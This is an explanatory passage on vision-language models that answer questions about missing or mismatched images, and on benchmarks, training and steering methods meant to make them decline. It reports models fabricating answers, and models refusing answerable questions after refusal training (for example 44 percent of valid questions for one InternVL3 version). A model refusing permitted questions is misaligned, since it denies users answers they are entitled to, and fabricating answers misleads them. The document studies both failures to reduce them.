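GPT-6.1 Terra refused about half of these questions when it had the video, but almost none when it had only the question. Perhaps a video that lacks the answer makes the gap easier to detect, while a question alone prompts the model to make something up. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so this doesn't hold for all models. Some responses not counted as refusals were guesses that the model marked as uncertain, so not all of them were mirages.

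### Why training and scoring reward an answer

Scoring by accuracy can penalise a model for correctly declining to answer questions about a missing image. When OneScene-Bench's questions about distance were asked without the photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B got 63.7 percent right, probably because the names of objects are a clue to where they are. Gemma-4-31B got 1.7 percent right because it declined nearly all the questions, so a ranking by accuracy would put it last.

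This happens whenever a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, and declining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores higher. By Chow's rule, declining would beat random guessing only if each wrong answer lost more than a third of a point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Adam Kalai and colleagues, makes this argument about language models.

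Ahmed and colleagues argue that the usual training penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the wording of a question makes "yes" the right answer 90 percent of the time and the image always settles the matter. A model that reads the image perfectly has an average penalty of 0. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent has an average penalty of 0.33:

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

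If the question's wording predicts the answer 99 percent of the time, the penalty for ignoring the image is only 0.06. In general, this penalty is the difference in loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images. It equals the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. When that amount is small, training does little to make the model use the image.

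Ordinary training examples always come with the right image. The training penalty therefore never depends on how the model would respond to a missing or unrelated one, and the model never lowers its penalty by declining to answer.

An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues supports this account. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions paired only with the right images, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 49 to 56 percent. The training also made the model more likely to answer when it shouldn't, raising its mirage rate on black and unrelated images from 45 to 96 percent.

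Language models have the same weakness with text alone. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether they decline to answer questions that have no supportable answer. Some of the questions rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary fact or depend on outdated information. The main finding, given in the paper's subtitle, is that "reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", so better reasoning apparently doesn't teach a model when to decline.

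### Recognising a gap without acting on it

Models can often identify an unanswerable question when asked directly whether it can be answered. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built a set of questions about ordinary photographs, half of which lacked the evidence needed for an answer. They compared a prompt that contained only the question with one that asked whether the question was answerable.

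| Models | Unanswerable questions declined, given only the question | Unanswerable questions identified when asked | Answerable questions wrongly called unanswerable when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

When one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, simply answered questions, a score computed from its internal activity still separated the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen conclude that the model detects that information is missing but doesn't act on it, and they suspect that ordinary training favours helpful answers over refusals.

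Asking a model to judge the evidence is only a partial solution, because the models also rejected many answerable questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, found a similar problem with questions about objects that were partly or fully hidden behind others. A prompt that told GPT-5-mini to check whether the object was visible raised its correct abstentions from 8.4 to 30.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2 to 54.7 percent.

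Models are also poor at predicting how often a missing input would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, part of the evidence for a question and asked what they would answer with the rest. One task was to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster. Adding the missing summary or poster changed the answer for a median of 70.1 percent of films, but the median predicted rate was below 10 percent. The prompt may have encouraged low predictions because it described repeating the same answer as normal. Without that remark, two of the models predicted more changes, but usually still too few.

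### Training models to decline

He and Chen trained two small models to first write a single letter for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then a reason and a response consistent with that letter. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to answer or decline rose from 56.7 to 86.3 percent, and the share for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 59.3 to 88.7 percent. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

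The smaller model's precision and recall were equal, so it must have made about as many errors of one kind as of the other. That means it wrongly declined about 14 percent of the answerable questions. The method helped much less on two benchmarks built in other ways, raising the share of correct decisions from 53.3 to 56.8 percent on one and from 50.6 to 55.4 percent on the other. The model seems to have learned more about the kind of gap in its training questions than about gaps in general.

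Ahmed and colleagues addressed unusable images more directly with a method called TIDE (training with informative-divergence evidence). It has two stages:

1. The connection between the vision and language parts of the model learns to match each question with the right image among five candidates.
2. The language part trains on four versions of every question. One has the right image, for which the target is the usual answer. The others have a black image, an unrelated image from the same field and an image from a different field, and for these the target is to decline.

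The researchers trained ten base models this way, some several times with different random seeds. Mirage rates on the unusable images fell from between 45 and 88 percent before training to between 3 and 18 percent afterwards. The table gives average results for the four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown with the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
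| Image from a different field: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest error to detect is a wrong image of the expected kind, such as another patient's X-ray. It contains plenty of information and resembles the training data, so a check for blank images and an out-of-distribution score would probably both miss it. The model has to compare the image with the question, and some questions don't contain enough detail to reveal a mismatch.

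The rate of wrong refusals varied with the random seed, from 3.5 to 25 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One version of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 2.9 percent but declined to answer 44 percent of questions that came with the right image. Developers can shift the balance between mirages and wrong refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal more or less likely.

Models need training on each kind of unusable image. When Ahmed and colleagues added only black images to the ordinary examples, mirages on black images disappeared, but the mirage rate on wrong images was 92 percent. Training the model to refuse unanswerable text questions about valid images left an overall mirage rate of 77 percent. Training on randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as training on carefully chosen ones.

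These tests used black images instead of no image, so they don't show directly what a trained model would do after a failed upload. The rates are also probably too high, because people agreed with the automatic judge on only about 60 percent of the responses it labeled as mirages. But the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent with almost no change in accuracy.

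### Partial evidence and tentative answers

When evidence is incomplete, a tentative guess is sometimes better than declining to answer. ClueProbe includes 429 questions whose answers the video doesn't show but helps to narrow down. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work will follow. The finished flooring is a good clue, so the model should ideally guess and mark its guess as uncertain.

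Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same videos and questions. When a question came with only partial evidence, one version was trained to refuse and the other to make a tentative guess. They then tested both with a prompt that allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Suitable guesses on partial evidence | Refusals on partial evidence | Refusals of answerable questions | Refusals of unanswerable questions |
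|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 86.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.0% | 91.6% | 15.7% | 99.2% |
| Trained to guess | 40.4% | 30.8% | 2.1% | 87.3% |

The version trained to refuse became too cautious even when the video showed the answer. The version trained to guess avoided this and still refused unanswerable questions about as often as the original. Allowing a model to give tentative answers may reduce the trade-off between inventing facts and discarding useful clues.

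### Steering the model's internal activity

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to change this behaviour without retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for one group of features that was more active when the model correctly chose "unanswerable" and another that was more active when it gave a correct answer. While the model processed a new question, they strengthened the first group and weakened the second, mainly on inputs where the first group was already active.

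UNK-VQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about images that includes an "unanswerable" option. On this set, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, got right from 33.2 to 50.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5 to 31.5 percent. With only an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, the model abstained on almost every question, so it got 93.8 percent of the unanswerable questions right but only 6.1 percent of the answerable ones.

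Steering was less effective when the image and question matched but the right option was missing from the list. It raised the share of pairs in which LLaVA-1.6 answered the normal question and rejected the altered one from 24.6 to 30.2 percent. Rejecting answers to which the model assigned a low probability raised this share to 41.3 percent.

The researchers also steered a small Qwen model on text questions from AbstentionBench. On mathematics problems, correct abstentions rose from 71.0 to 88.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3 to 69.2 percent. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, steering gave a worse balance between the two than not steering. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the gap in such a question becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning, whereas they steer the model before it has written anything.
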